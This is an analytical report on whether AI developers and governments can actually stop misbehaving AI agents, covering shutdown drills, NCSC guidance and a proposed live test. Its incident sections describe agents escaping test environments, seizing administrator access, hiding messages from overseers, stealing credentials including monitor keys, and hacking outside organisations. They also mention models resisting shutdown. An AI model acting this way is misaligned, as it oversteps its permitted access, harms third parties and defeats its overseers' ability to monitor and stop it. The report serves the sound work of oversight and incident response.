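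A company can easily game a live test of part of its service by choosing an easy part, such as its newest and best-maintained data centre or one with few customers. A full shutdown is harder to game, but the company could still count the planned retirement of an old model as a full shutdown, even though few people use the model and they have had months of notice. Only a full shutdown tests a complete restart, when every machine may need the same login service or stored files at once.

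### Do exercises improve later performance?

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence, because they rehearse for rare emergencies and record the results. In *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training* (2008), Draycott and colleagues studied births in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck, known as shoulder dystocia. They compared the years before and after Southmead Hospital in Bristol introduced yearly practical training for all its maternity staff. Among babies with shoulder dystocia, the share injured at birth fell from 9.3 to 2.3 per cent. This is a large effect on a real outcome, but the study had no control group, so other improvements at the hospital could explain part of it.

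A randomised trial in Scotland, THISTLE (Lenguerrand and colleagues, 2020), was less encouraging. Twelve maternity units were to start similar training in a random order, and the researchers counted full-term babies in poor condition five minutes after birth. In the main analysis, the odds of this with training were 0.79 times the odds without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.01, so the result fits anything from a substantial benefit to none. When the researchers used the dates on which units actually began, the ratio was 1.01. Two units never ran the training and others changed it considerably, so part of the problem may have been that training that works at one enthusiastic hospital is hard to reproduce elsewhere. This would concern any regulator that required every AI developer to run drills.

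Discussing an exercise afterward seems to improve later performance a good deal. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013) combined 46 samples, totaling about 2,100 participants. Those who held debriefs outperformed those who didn't by 0.67 standard deviations, which would put the average debriefed participant ahead of about three quarters of the others. But many of these studies measured performance on further training tasks, which is easier to improve than performance in a crisis.

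People's skills also fade without practice. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur and colleagues combined earlier experiments and found that performance fell by 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. By then, the typical person would do worse than about 92 per cent of people who had just finished training. A yearly shutdown drill may therefore be too infrequent to keep staff skilled, even if it is frequent enough to check the equipment.

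Research in computer security suggests that drills help little if they catch people out without giving them any practice. Ho and colleagues (2025) followed about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system who received fake phishing emails over eight months. Employees who got training after falling for one did only 1.7 percentage points better than untrained colleagues. The evidence as a whole supports hands-on drills with a serious discussion afterwards, repeated more than once a year. None of it concerns AI shutdowns, and an AI developer shouldn't expect an improvement as large as Southmead's.

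### British guidance on stopping an agent

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had acted outside their instructions. The advice is for organisations that build or run highly autonomous agents, and it will lapse when the NCSC issues formal guidance. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in an NCSC statement that month that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

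In *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the journalist Graham Turner quotes the NCSC as saying that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The NCSC adds that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that organisations may also have to restrict its network access quickly and interrupt its communication with the machines that run the model.

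Shutdown measures differ in what they stop. Ending the agent's process, the program that passes messages between the model and the tools it uses, stops that agent but not a second copy elsewhere. Cutting network access prevents anything inside the agent's sandbox, the closed environment where it runs, from reaching outside services. Cutting the link to the model leaves every copy without new instructions. None of these measures cancels work that the agent has already handed to someone else's computer.

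Few organisations seem to have tried any of this. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a Kiteworks survey in which 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data security products and benefits from such findings, so the exact figure calls for some caution.

### A specimen test of an AI shutdown

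This test is an illustration, and other people might reasonably choose different time limits. It begins with a harmless agent, controlled by an outside evaluator, that copies a marked dummy file to the evaluator's server. The developer's monitors ought to catch this copying. The agent also starts a small program on a rented computer, schedules a payment from a test account and saves a copy of its login details.

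The developer tells customers and regulators that a test will happen within a given three-month period, but doesn't tell its responders or the executive who would order the stop. Four or five people, including the evaluator, know the date, and any of them can call the test off if it starts to cause harm. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running experiments with agents in office hours before moving to nights and weekends. The same order makes sense for shutdown tests, so the first could be on a weekday morning and later ones at night.

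The test should cover two models, the one with the most customers and the most capable one used inside the company. The internal model matters because it may have weaker safeguards and more access to the company's own systems. A developer that tested only the public model would not learn whether its researchers would interrupt their own work.

Every data centre shuts down a small share of its machines, and one shuts down completely. The evaluator picks that one at random on the day, from a list that includes cloud partners' sites, so that nobody can prepare it specially. A site that has been picked can't be picked again until all the others have been. Ordinary customers' requests can move to another site, but the test agent's work must not restart anywhere.

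The developer should test an agent separately at each level of network access it uses. The consultant Carl Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes the agency's four levels. At level 1 an agent can reach the whole internet, at level 2 only approved destinations, and at level 3 only the model's own service. At level 4 it has no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox. Level 1 leaves the most connections for responders to find and cut. At level 4 there is no outside link to the model, so they have to stop the local machine.

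The responders should also test each of the NCSC's measures separately, on its own copy of the agent. If they used every measure on one copy, a working measure could hide faults in the others, as the spare computers did on Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer.

The evaluator records six times:

| Event | Evidence | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copies the marked file | Evaluator's server | Start of the test |
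| A monitor raises the alarm | Monitoring logs | 5 minutes after the copy |
| An authorised person orders a stop | Signed order | 30 minutes after the alarm |
| The last machine stops producing output | Model logs and power readings | 1 minute after the order |
| The last outside program and login stop working | Evaluator's servers | 15 minutes after the order |
| Normal service resumes | Requests from outside | 4 hours after permission to restart |

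The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, the rule is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The rule is useful because it makes a pause the default, but it is rather slow, considering what happened at Knight in 45 minutes. A developer that passed every stage of the specimen test could still let an agent's outside programs run for 50 minutes.

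Proving that nothing continued is harder than timing the stop, because outside services may still be carrying out the agent's earlier instructions. The evaluator should keep monitoring for three days, long enough to catch many scheduled tasks, and check whether the payment went out. The logs should be tamper-proof, as the NCSC recommends, and each agent should have its own identity so that investigators can trace every action. The evaluator could also hide an extra program that the responders don't know about. If their checks after the stop miss it, their assurance that nothing else is running deserves little trust.

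Recovery is part of the test. Before the restart, staff check unfinished transactions, issue new login details and confirm that they are starting the right version of the model. The restart is approved by a named person other than the one who ordered the stop. Staff also have to remove everything the test left behind. In October 2011, a trading desk at Knight went on using test data on the Monday after a weekend disaster-recovery exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million.

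### Objections to live tests

Testing a shutdown by switching off a model may harm customers. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that work built around a model could be "disrupted overnight" if it became unavailable. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security added that smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. This risk is a good reason to start with a small share of machines, warn customers and exclude hospitals until they have a working fallback. It doesn't justify never testing, since a real emergency would interrupt the same customers without warning. A developer can also test a full shutdown before a model's general release, when few people depend on it, and then test one data centre at a time afterwards. However, the full test would then take place before the model had most of the customers and connections that make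 a shutdown difficult.

The Indian Express also warns that attackers could take over a shutdown mechanism and use it themselves. Requiring two people to approve a stop would reduce this danger but would slow the response, and one of the two might not answer the phone. A red team could try to seize the mechanism as part of the test, which would at least show how exposed it is. But frequent testing gives more people the necessary access, so some danger remains.

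The most serious drawback of testing is probably false confidence, because a developer could pass a narrow test and advertise it as proof that its models are under control. Publishing the test's scope, all recorded times and all failures would make this harder, especially if an outsider chose the data centre. Readers could then see, for example, that the test did not cover any cloud partners. A developer that reports only its successes should get little credit for them.

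The model might also recognise the test and behave well until it is over. This matters less for the parts of a shutdown that don't need the model's cooperation, such as cutting its power or network connection. In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the developer shouldn't rely on good behaviour. The developer can keep the test plan off every system the model can read, and instruct the test agent to keep itself running by any means available inside the sandbox. If the responders can stop an agent that is trying to continue, it matters much less whether the agent knew about the test. They might still fail against a more capable model that thought of something the test agent didn't.

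## What have AI developers and governments actually rehearsed?

In December 2023, OpenAI promised a much simpler exercise than the specimen test above. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made a specialist team responsible for running safety drills and recommended at least one a year (OpenAI, 2023). Staff would practise for fast-moving emergencies, settle on default responses to foreseeable ones, and build "muscle memory". OpenAI also wanted to test whether those responses would hold up under the pressures of its business and culture. This last aim was the most valuable because it concerned the company's willingness to act.

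OpenAI's yearly minimum for drills was only a recommendation. The Safety Advisory Group would call for the drills, but the company's leadership had its usual final say, so the executives whose judgement a drill would test could have cancelled it.

### Red-teaming in place of drills

In April 2025 OpenAI gave drills a lower priority. It said it was turning to "a more durable approach", in which it would continuously red-team its safeguards and assess how well they worked. This reasoning has some merit, because a yearly drill covers one scenario on one day, and OpenAI was by then releasing models more often, so it needed methods it could repeat for each model.

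OpenAI gave examples of what it might measure. Red-teamers could record how much effort it takes to get dangerous help from a model, or how many accounts they can open before anyone notices. They could also test what share of harmful requests the monitors catch and how often the monitors raise false alarms. Other measures include how quickly human reviewers find and act on abuse, and how long engineers take to close a known loophole. On these questions, the results would be better evidence than a tabletop exercise because they would come from real attempts to beat the safeguards and from the reviewers' everyday work.

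However, red-teaming tests whether safeguards hold, while an emergency plan is for when they fail. If a red team gets past the monitors on a Friday evening, it writes a report and engineers fix the weakness the following week. Nobody has to track down the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, or tell the chief executive that half the company's customers may lose access by midnight. OpenAI kept its fast-track procedure for urgent risks in the 2025 version, so its leaders still had to be ready to act together at short notice, but practising this had become a lower priority. OpenAI's reason is a good argument for more red-teaming, but it supports holding fewer drills only if the company didn't have the staff for both.

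It is unclear how many drills, if any, OpenAI had held by then. Its list of changes gives no number, and "deprioritize" could mean anything from fewer drills to none. In October 2026, however, a spokesperson said that OpenAI "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. These sound like tabletop exercises. The statement does not specify how often they take place, whether the chief executive joins in or whether anyone has practised ordering a stop.

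OpenAI announced another rewrite of the framework in August 2026, but it is unclear whether this has brought drills back. The answer still matters because OpenAI said, when it introduced its newer governance framework, that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. If drills return, OpenAI will have to decide who runs them, because in July 2026 it disbanded the Preparedness team, which originally had that job.

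OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). If OpenAI worked this out by running its monitors on the old records, that was a reasonable test of detection, but it didn't test the response, because the staff on duty would still have had to take the alert seriously and follow OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing. The company could rehearse the response by sending the same alert to responders who don't know it comes from an old case, and timing what they do.

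### Planning for the political aftermath

Anthropic's record is harder to assess. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) credited the company's policy with "incident readiness exercises". But the policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten, only promised these exercises, and the assessment doesn't show that any took place. Axios reports that Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether its AI monitors can spot sabotage by a model than on shutting systems down automatically. Such tests provide evidence about whether Anthropic would notice a danger, but not about whether it would decide to shut a system down or whether the shutdown mechanism would work.

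In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what might happen after an AI catastrophe. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprints the report. The executives think the most likely disaster is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin with a swarm of agents escaping from a company's internal testing environment, or a criminal finding an unexpected use for an already available model. But their planning "focuses mainly on racing to educate members of Congress". They see no chance of new regulation for now and want to influence the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster. Anthropic declined to comment.

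This rehearsal covers the aftermath of a disaster and has little bearing on whether anyone could stop it. An executive who practises briefing senators may learn which of them understand the technology and what laws they are likely to propose, but not whether the engineer on call can reach every data centre. The two kinds of planning may overlap, since a team that discusses escaped agents will probably also discuss how to contain them. Several people in the industry told Axios they expected a major incident within six to twelve months, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. If the companies' leaders share that view, they have a strong reason to practise shutdowns before they practise briefings.

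None of this evidence covers shutdown drills at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. DeepMind could draw on Google's experience with DiRT, though staff use those exercises to practise keeping services running. Any of these companies may hold drills without announcing them, perhaps to avoid alarming customers or revealing weaknesses to attackers.

Silence is therefore weak evidence that a company holds no drills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely that a company holds a yearly drill, and that a company with drills would publicise them 20 per cent of the time. If the outsider searches thoroughly and finds nothing, then

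P(drills held | nothing published) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

and belief falls only from 50 to 44 per cent. If a law required publication and 95 per cent of companies with drills obeyed it, the same silence would lower belief to about 5 per cent. A less thorough search would justify an even smaller change in either case.

### Exercises for officials

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* describes it as the first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. More than 50 AI experts from governments and companies took part, including officials from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir. CISA did not disclose the scenario, which is normal for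 such exercises. A CISA official said it explored current threats and how the government and companies could share information about them.

The main result was that CISA learned whom to contact at the companies in an AI-related incident and the companies learned whom to contact in government, which is modest but useful. But the exercise concerned an attack on an AI system, in which the developer would be a victim asking for help. Deciding whether to switch off its own misbehaving model would be a very different situation for the developer.

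CISA held a second exercise in San Francisco in September 2024 and published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents. CISA did not publish the June scenario, however, so outsiders can't judge how well anyone responded in that exercise.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, simulated something closer to a shutdown decision in Washington on 8 April 2025. The scenario in its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) starts with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory may have lost control of a system. Signs then emerge of foreign interference and weak infrastructure, and that China may have discovered artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at every intellectual task. Participants played American government bodies such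 as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers such as China. They had to decide how far to trust the intelligence and what response would be proportionate.

One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and that it seemed impossible to write one that would cover every threat. The Institute said the results would inform its research on loss of control. Its short published account describes the scenario but omits the number of participants, what the teams decided and how long they took, so outsiders can't tell whether the teams handled it well. Huang's remark is one person's impression, but researchers at RAND heard much the same from a larger group.

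RAND's exercises belong to a series called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions in which ten to sixteen people play the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Participants need no preparation, so it is easy to repeat a scenario with different people. RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025.

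In the first half, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when investigators have established that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own. By then the agents have spread around the world and are taking control of factories.

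The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent China from acting elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they urgently wanted China's help locking down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the response in the second week. They therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

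In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down infected machines, but they thought the government's ability to do so was poor. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was even possible. Many of the robots might have come from foreign manufacturers, whose cooperation the government would need. Some participants suggested building a physical off switch into such machines, since a compromised machine might ignore an order sent over a network. In two runs, they discussed whether putting switches in so many products would threaten security and civil rights. Participants wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had neither thought one through nor built the capabilities to carry it out.

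These findings are opinions about the government's abilities, since nobody tried to shut anything down. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and the mix varied a good deal across the four groups. One group had eleven analysts and one official, while another had only current and former officials. The doubts about shutdown are more convincing because such different groups shared them, although all four faced much the same scenario.

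The scenario also begins after the agents have spread beyond where their developer can shut them down. A similar exercise would have to begin days earlier, with one strange alert at the company, to test whether a developer would act in time.

It would also need the developer's staff. RAND published its scenario, its methods and a detailed summary of the discussions, but its breakdown of participants has no category for people from AI companies. Participants said they would need the companies' expertise because most AI specialists work in the private sector. CISA included OpenAI in its June 2024 exercise but kept the scenario secret. So outsiders can study how officials and analysts reasoned about a rogue AI, but not how a developer responded when an official asked it to stop a model.

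### What 24 governments have on record

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) drew mainly on laws, official announcements and other public documents to assess how ready 24 countries were for the risks of advanced AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge led the work. One of the assessment's 130 yes-or-no questions was whether a country had held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario between January 2024 and August 2026.

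The researchers did not publish separate totals for these questions. They combined the answer on exercises with others into a grade for incident response, and around 40 per cent of the countries reached one of the two highest grades. Each of those countries needed at least:

- an emergency plan that covers AI;
- coordination between agencies, a review after an incident, or evidence that systems had recovered;
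- an emergency exercise with an AI scenario, or experience of handling a real AI incident.

A country could therefore earn the highest grade without holding an exercise, so it doesn't follow that 40 per cent of the countries had rehearsed. Handling a real incident may well be better practice than a tabletop exercise, but some incidents are small. A government that has dealt with a faulty chatbot may be no better prepared for agents that have escaped their developer's control.

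The index is more informative about exercises between countries. At least seven of the 24 countries have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. Joining one is a requirement for the two highest grades for exchanging information across borders, which seven countries received. The total could be higher, because a country that had joined such an exercise would still have received a lower grade if it had no agreement to share information about AI and had issued no joint warning or guidance.

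The researchers' category of "AI scenarios" is broad, though. One of their sources was exercise reports from regional groups such as APCERT, a network of computer emergency teams in Asia and the Pacific. An exercise in which criminals used AI to write convincing scam emails would probably count, even though no participant would have to stop a model. The word "exercise" can also be misleading. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on an "international joint testing exercise", but it evaluated AI agents and was not an emergency drill.

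The index also covers real interventions. Five countries received one of the two highest grades for controlling AI systems in use. Those grades require arrangements for suspending or withdrawing a system, or for a human to take over, and authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024. These cases are better evidence of willingness to intervene than an exercise would be, but a regulator that has restricted a consumer product might still hesitate to halt a model that hospitals depend on.

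A "no" in the index means that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they checked. They warn that they may have missed some arrangements and that governments differ in how much they publish. Emergency exercises are especially easy to miss because governments often keep them confidential. The researchers also chose countries partly because public information was available, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of the world.

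The World Internet Conference recommends multinational exercises for AI and cites Polaris II, a simulation the World Health Organization ran in April 2026, as a model. Polaris II tested whether countries could share information, mobilise staff and coordinate across borders during a major outbreak. For AI emergencies, the conference suggests that countries start by naming specialist contacts and agreeing on deadlines for responding and rules for when to escalate.

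## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute broke into computer systems or acted against people outside the test. Each incident was an unplanned test of whether anyone would notice the danger, decide to act and manage to stop it. Staff couldn't prepare as they might for a drill. But no outside evaluator timed the responses, and most of the dates come from the organisations whose responses are being assessed.

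The table covers the main incidents at AI developers. A dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Containment | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face first; OpenAI on 19 July | By OpenAI, 19–29 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Claude models enter other organisations' systems | From April | In a review after 21 July | – | – | 30 July |
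| OpenAI agents overstep on US government websites | Summer | – | – | – | 25 September |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | 20 September | Training paused from 20 September | – | 25 September |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face in search of the evaluation's answers. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. On 16 July Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible.

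OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

Accounts date OpenAI's discovery of the breach to either 19 or 20 July because OpenAI made two discoveries, described in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged agents misbehaving inside OpenAI's own systems, but nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. By then, nine days had passed since the attack began and a week since it ended. A letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cites a Reuters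 report that OpenAI did not notice for a week, which roughly fits these dates.

OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal file service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

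The agents' activity then knocked out the file service late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July, and restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's monitoring worked and its staff correctly identified the source, but they decided not to stop the evaluation. Stopping it would have wasted some computing time and delayed a test result, and no customer would have noticed, so commercial pressure doesn't explain the decision very well. It seems more likely that the staff had trouble recognising an emergency, because agents are supposed to hack in a hacking evaluation.

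Information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for incident response. Responders knew about the agents' message board on 27 June, but OpenAI acknowledges that these leaders were unaware of both the board and the significance of its messages when they dealt with the outage on 5 and 6 July. An unannounced drill that began with a minor alert and recorded who heard about it might have exposed this problem.

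OpenAI's recovery from the incident failed when it restarted the evaluations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the United Nations General Assembly, published a brief on the incident on 21 September. According to the summary of the panel's account in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI rebuilt the file service and wiped the message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the restart. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the models still behaved in the same way.

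### Ten days to complete a stop

The alarm on 19 July went off at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from one of OpenAI's stores. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. A delay that would have been harmless in a tabletop exercise gave the agents time to get credentials they could have used to interfere with the responders. OpenAI doesn't report that they did.

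After the evaluation was stopped, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, both on 20 July. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July OpenAI had received reports that everything using this family of research models had shut down. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the main model involved and models derived from it. Staff then found another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, still running with little traffic. They shut it down on 29 July.

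In this incident, the shutdown missed a checkpoint, just as the Control Room could miss a new data centre that nobody had connected to it. The checkpoint had little traffic and may have done no harm, but for six days people at OpenAI could have believed that the shutdown was complete when it wasn't.

The technical report also describes the changes OpenAI was making afterwards, which suggest what the responders lacked in July. OpenAI was building a company-wide tool to find and halt evaluations by type of agent or task. It was also writing rules on how serious an event must be before staff escalate it, and clarifying who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The company already had its AI Safety Incident Response Plan when the incident began, but concluded that the plan needed a separate procedure for misbehaving models.

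### What independent reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI risks, to examine the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The two groups published 91 pages, mainly about how the agents worked together.

That week includes the attack but not most of the response. It excludes the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation run, the first discovery that agents had taken over the file service, and the ten-day effort to stop them. Outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of these events. The account is more believable because it includes details that embarrass the company, notably the advice of 27 June, and OpenAI also concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Even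 if what OpenAI reports is honest, it may have left things out.

Some members of Congress suspected that it had. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about evidence that the agents' campaign had been "more sprawling and significant" than the company had disclosed. He also cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. Representative Greg Casar, who had led a group of 31 lawmakers who asked for internal logs, noted that METR considered it an open question whether the events were part of a broader pattern. In a follow-up letter, he complained that OpenAI's answer did not commit the company to safeguards that would guarantee the events could not recur. No developer could honestly guarantee that, but OpenAI could have released some of the logs with sensitive details removed.

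### Incidents found by looking back

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and entered real organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed the first three on 30 July and that the evaluations dated back to April. Some of the incidents had therefore gone unrecognised for up to three months. The tests had probably ended by then, so the incidents are mainly evidence about how well such problems are noticed.

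Anthropic deserves some credit for this search, because it could have treated the Hugging Face incident as a competitor's problem. But Rep. Greg Casar asked for more information, including how many times in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside the container it was allowed to work in. According to his office, Anthropic did not answer that question or release the logs he had requested.

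OpenAI found many more cases once it started looking. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These cases varied greatly in seriousness. In a 28 July update to its first public statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) said it had found no other activity of similar severity or scale, but the review was then still at an early stage.

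Some of the later cases involved the US government. On 25 September OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two. Agents using data from the Securities and Exchange Commission posted freely available information elsewhere on the internet without being told to. At the Department of Education, agents found developers' keys for accessing government data but collected only public information. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into one of the department's websites. OpenAI had not confirmed this. OpenAI warned the agencies, and both said they had found no harm to their data. The cases were minor, but the public did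 not learn of them for weeks or months.

Developers can use these searches to measure how well their live monitoring works. Suppose a developer searches its old records and finds 50 incidents, and its monitors had flagged 10 of them at the time. The monitors then caught at most 20 per cent of incidents, because the search may have missed some too. A developer could publish this figure every few months without revealing which organisations were affected. The figure would be a better estimate of the chance of noticing an incident than a drill result, because it would come from events that nobody had staged.

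### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice after these incidents.

| | Summer pause | Autumn pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models |
| Length | Two weeks; longer for some work | 11 days, from 20 September |
| What continued or restarted earlier | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Work on less capable models |
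| What OpenAI did before resuming | Strengthened isolation and extended monitoring | Tested containment with teams of agents and fixed the flaws they found |

OpenAI's first response, immediately after the July incident, was broader than its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. It halted inference in its research clusters for frontier models whose runs could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which work could resume. The two-week pause, which it announced on 18 August, applied only to its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and, according to *Path to Astra*, restarted it on 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) accurately described the pause as covering "some aspects" of training.

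OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It published no figures, but the claim is plausible because many experiments on Astra were still waiting in August for engineers to move them to more secure systems. The new monitoring also added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the inference it covered. A company trying only to reassure the public would have been unlikely to choose such an expensive permanent measure.

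The autumn pause began faster. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models the same day. The pause date comes from OpenAI's later statement, quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI had therefore stopped training five days before it announced the pause on 25 September, so the pause was not a reaction to the news about government websites, which broke hours before the announcement.

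According to Condon, it said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. The statement is reasonable, but outsiders can't check whether it is confident.

Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It concluded that there was no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This red-team exercise was useful because it attacked real systems and found faults, but OpenAI's conclusion leaves open whether a determined agent could find a difficult route.

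Outsiders learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood had published a pilot review from earlier in the year, in which they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI alone therefore decided when to stop, what it had to fix and when to start again. In its August announcement, OpenAI did not name the person who ordered the summer pause. Its board's Safety and Security Committee received briefings on the July response.

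Training had resumed, but some restrictions remained in November. OpenAI wrote on 18 November that it now considered training frontier models responsible only if they had no live internet access during training. It also wrote that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. OpenAI was still holding back GPT‑6.1 Astra.

### A pause with published conditions

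In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools an attacker would have. It responded by pausing its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

AISI promised that before resuming those evaluations it would control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations while they ran, and reconsider how it designed the tests and their environments. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations that week. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

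AISI's pause is easier to assess than OpenAI's, because AISI said in advance what would end it. AISI still judged for itself whether it had met the conditions, but readers could compare its October report with its August promises. It also had less to lose, since it doesn't sell models or compete with companies that do. But publishing conditions would not have been much harder for OpenAI than for AISI. OpenAI could have said on 25 September that it would restart after a red-team exercise and an outside check of the repairs.

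### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

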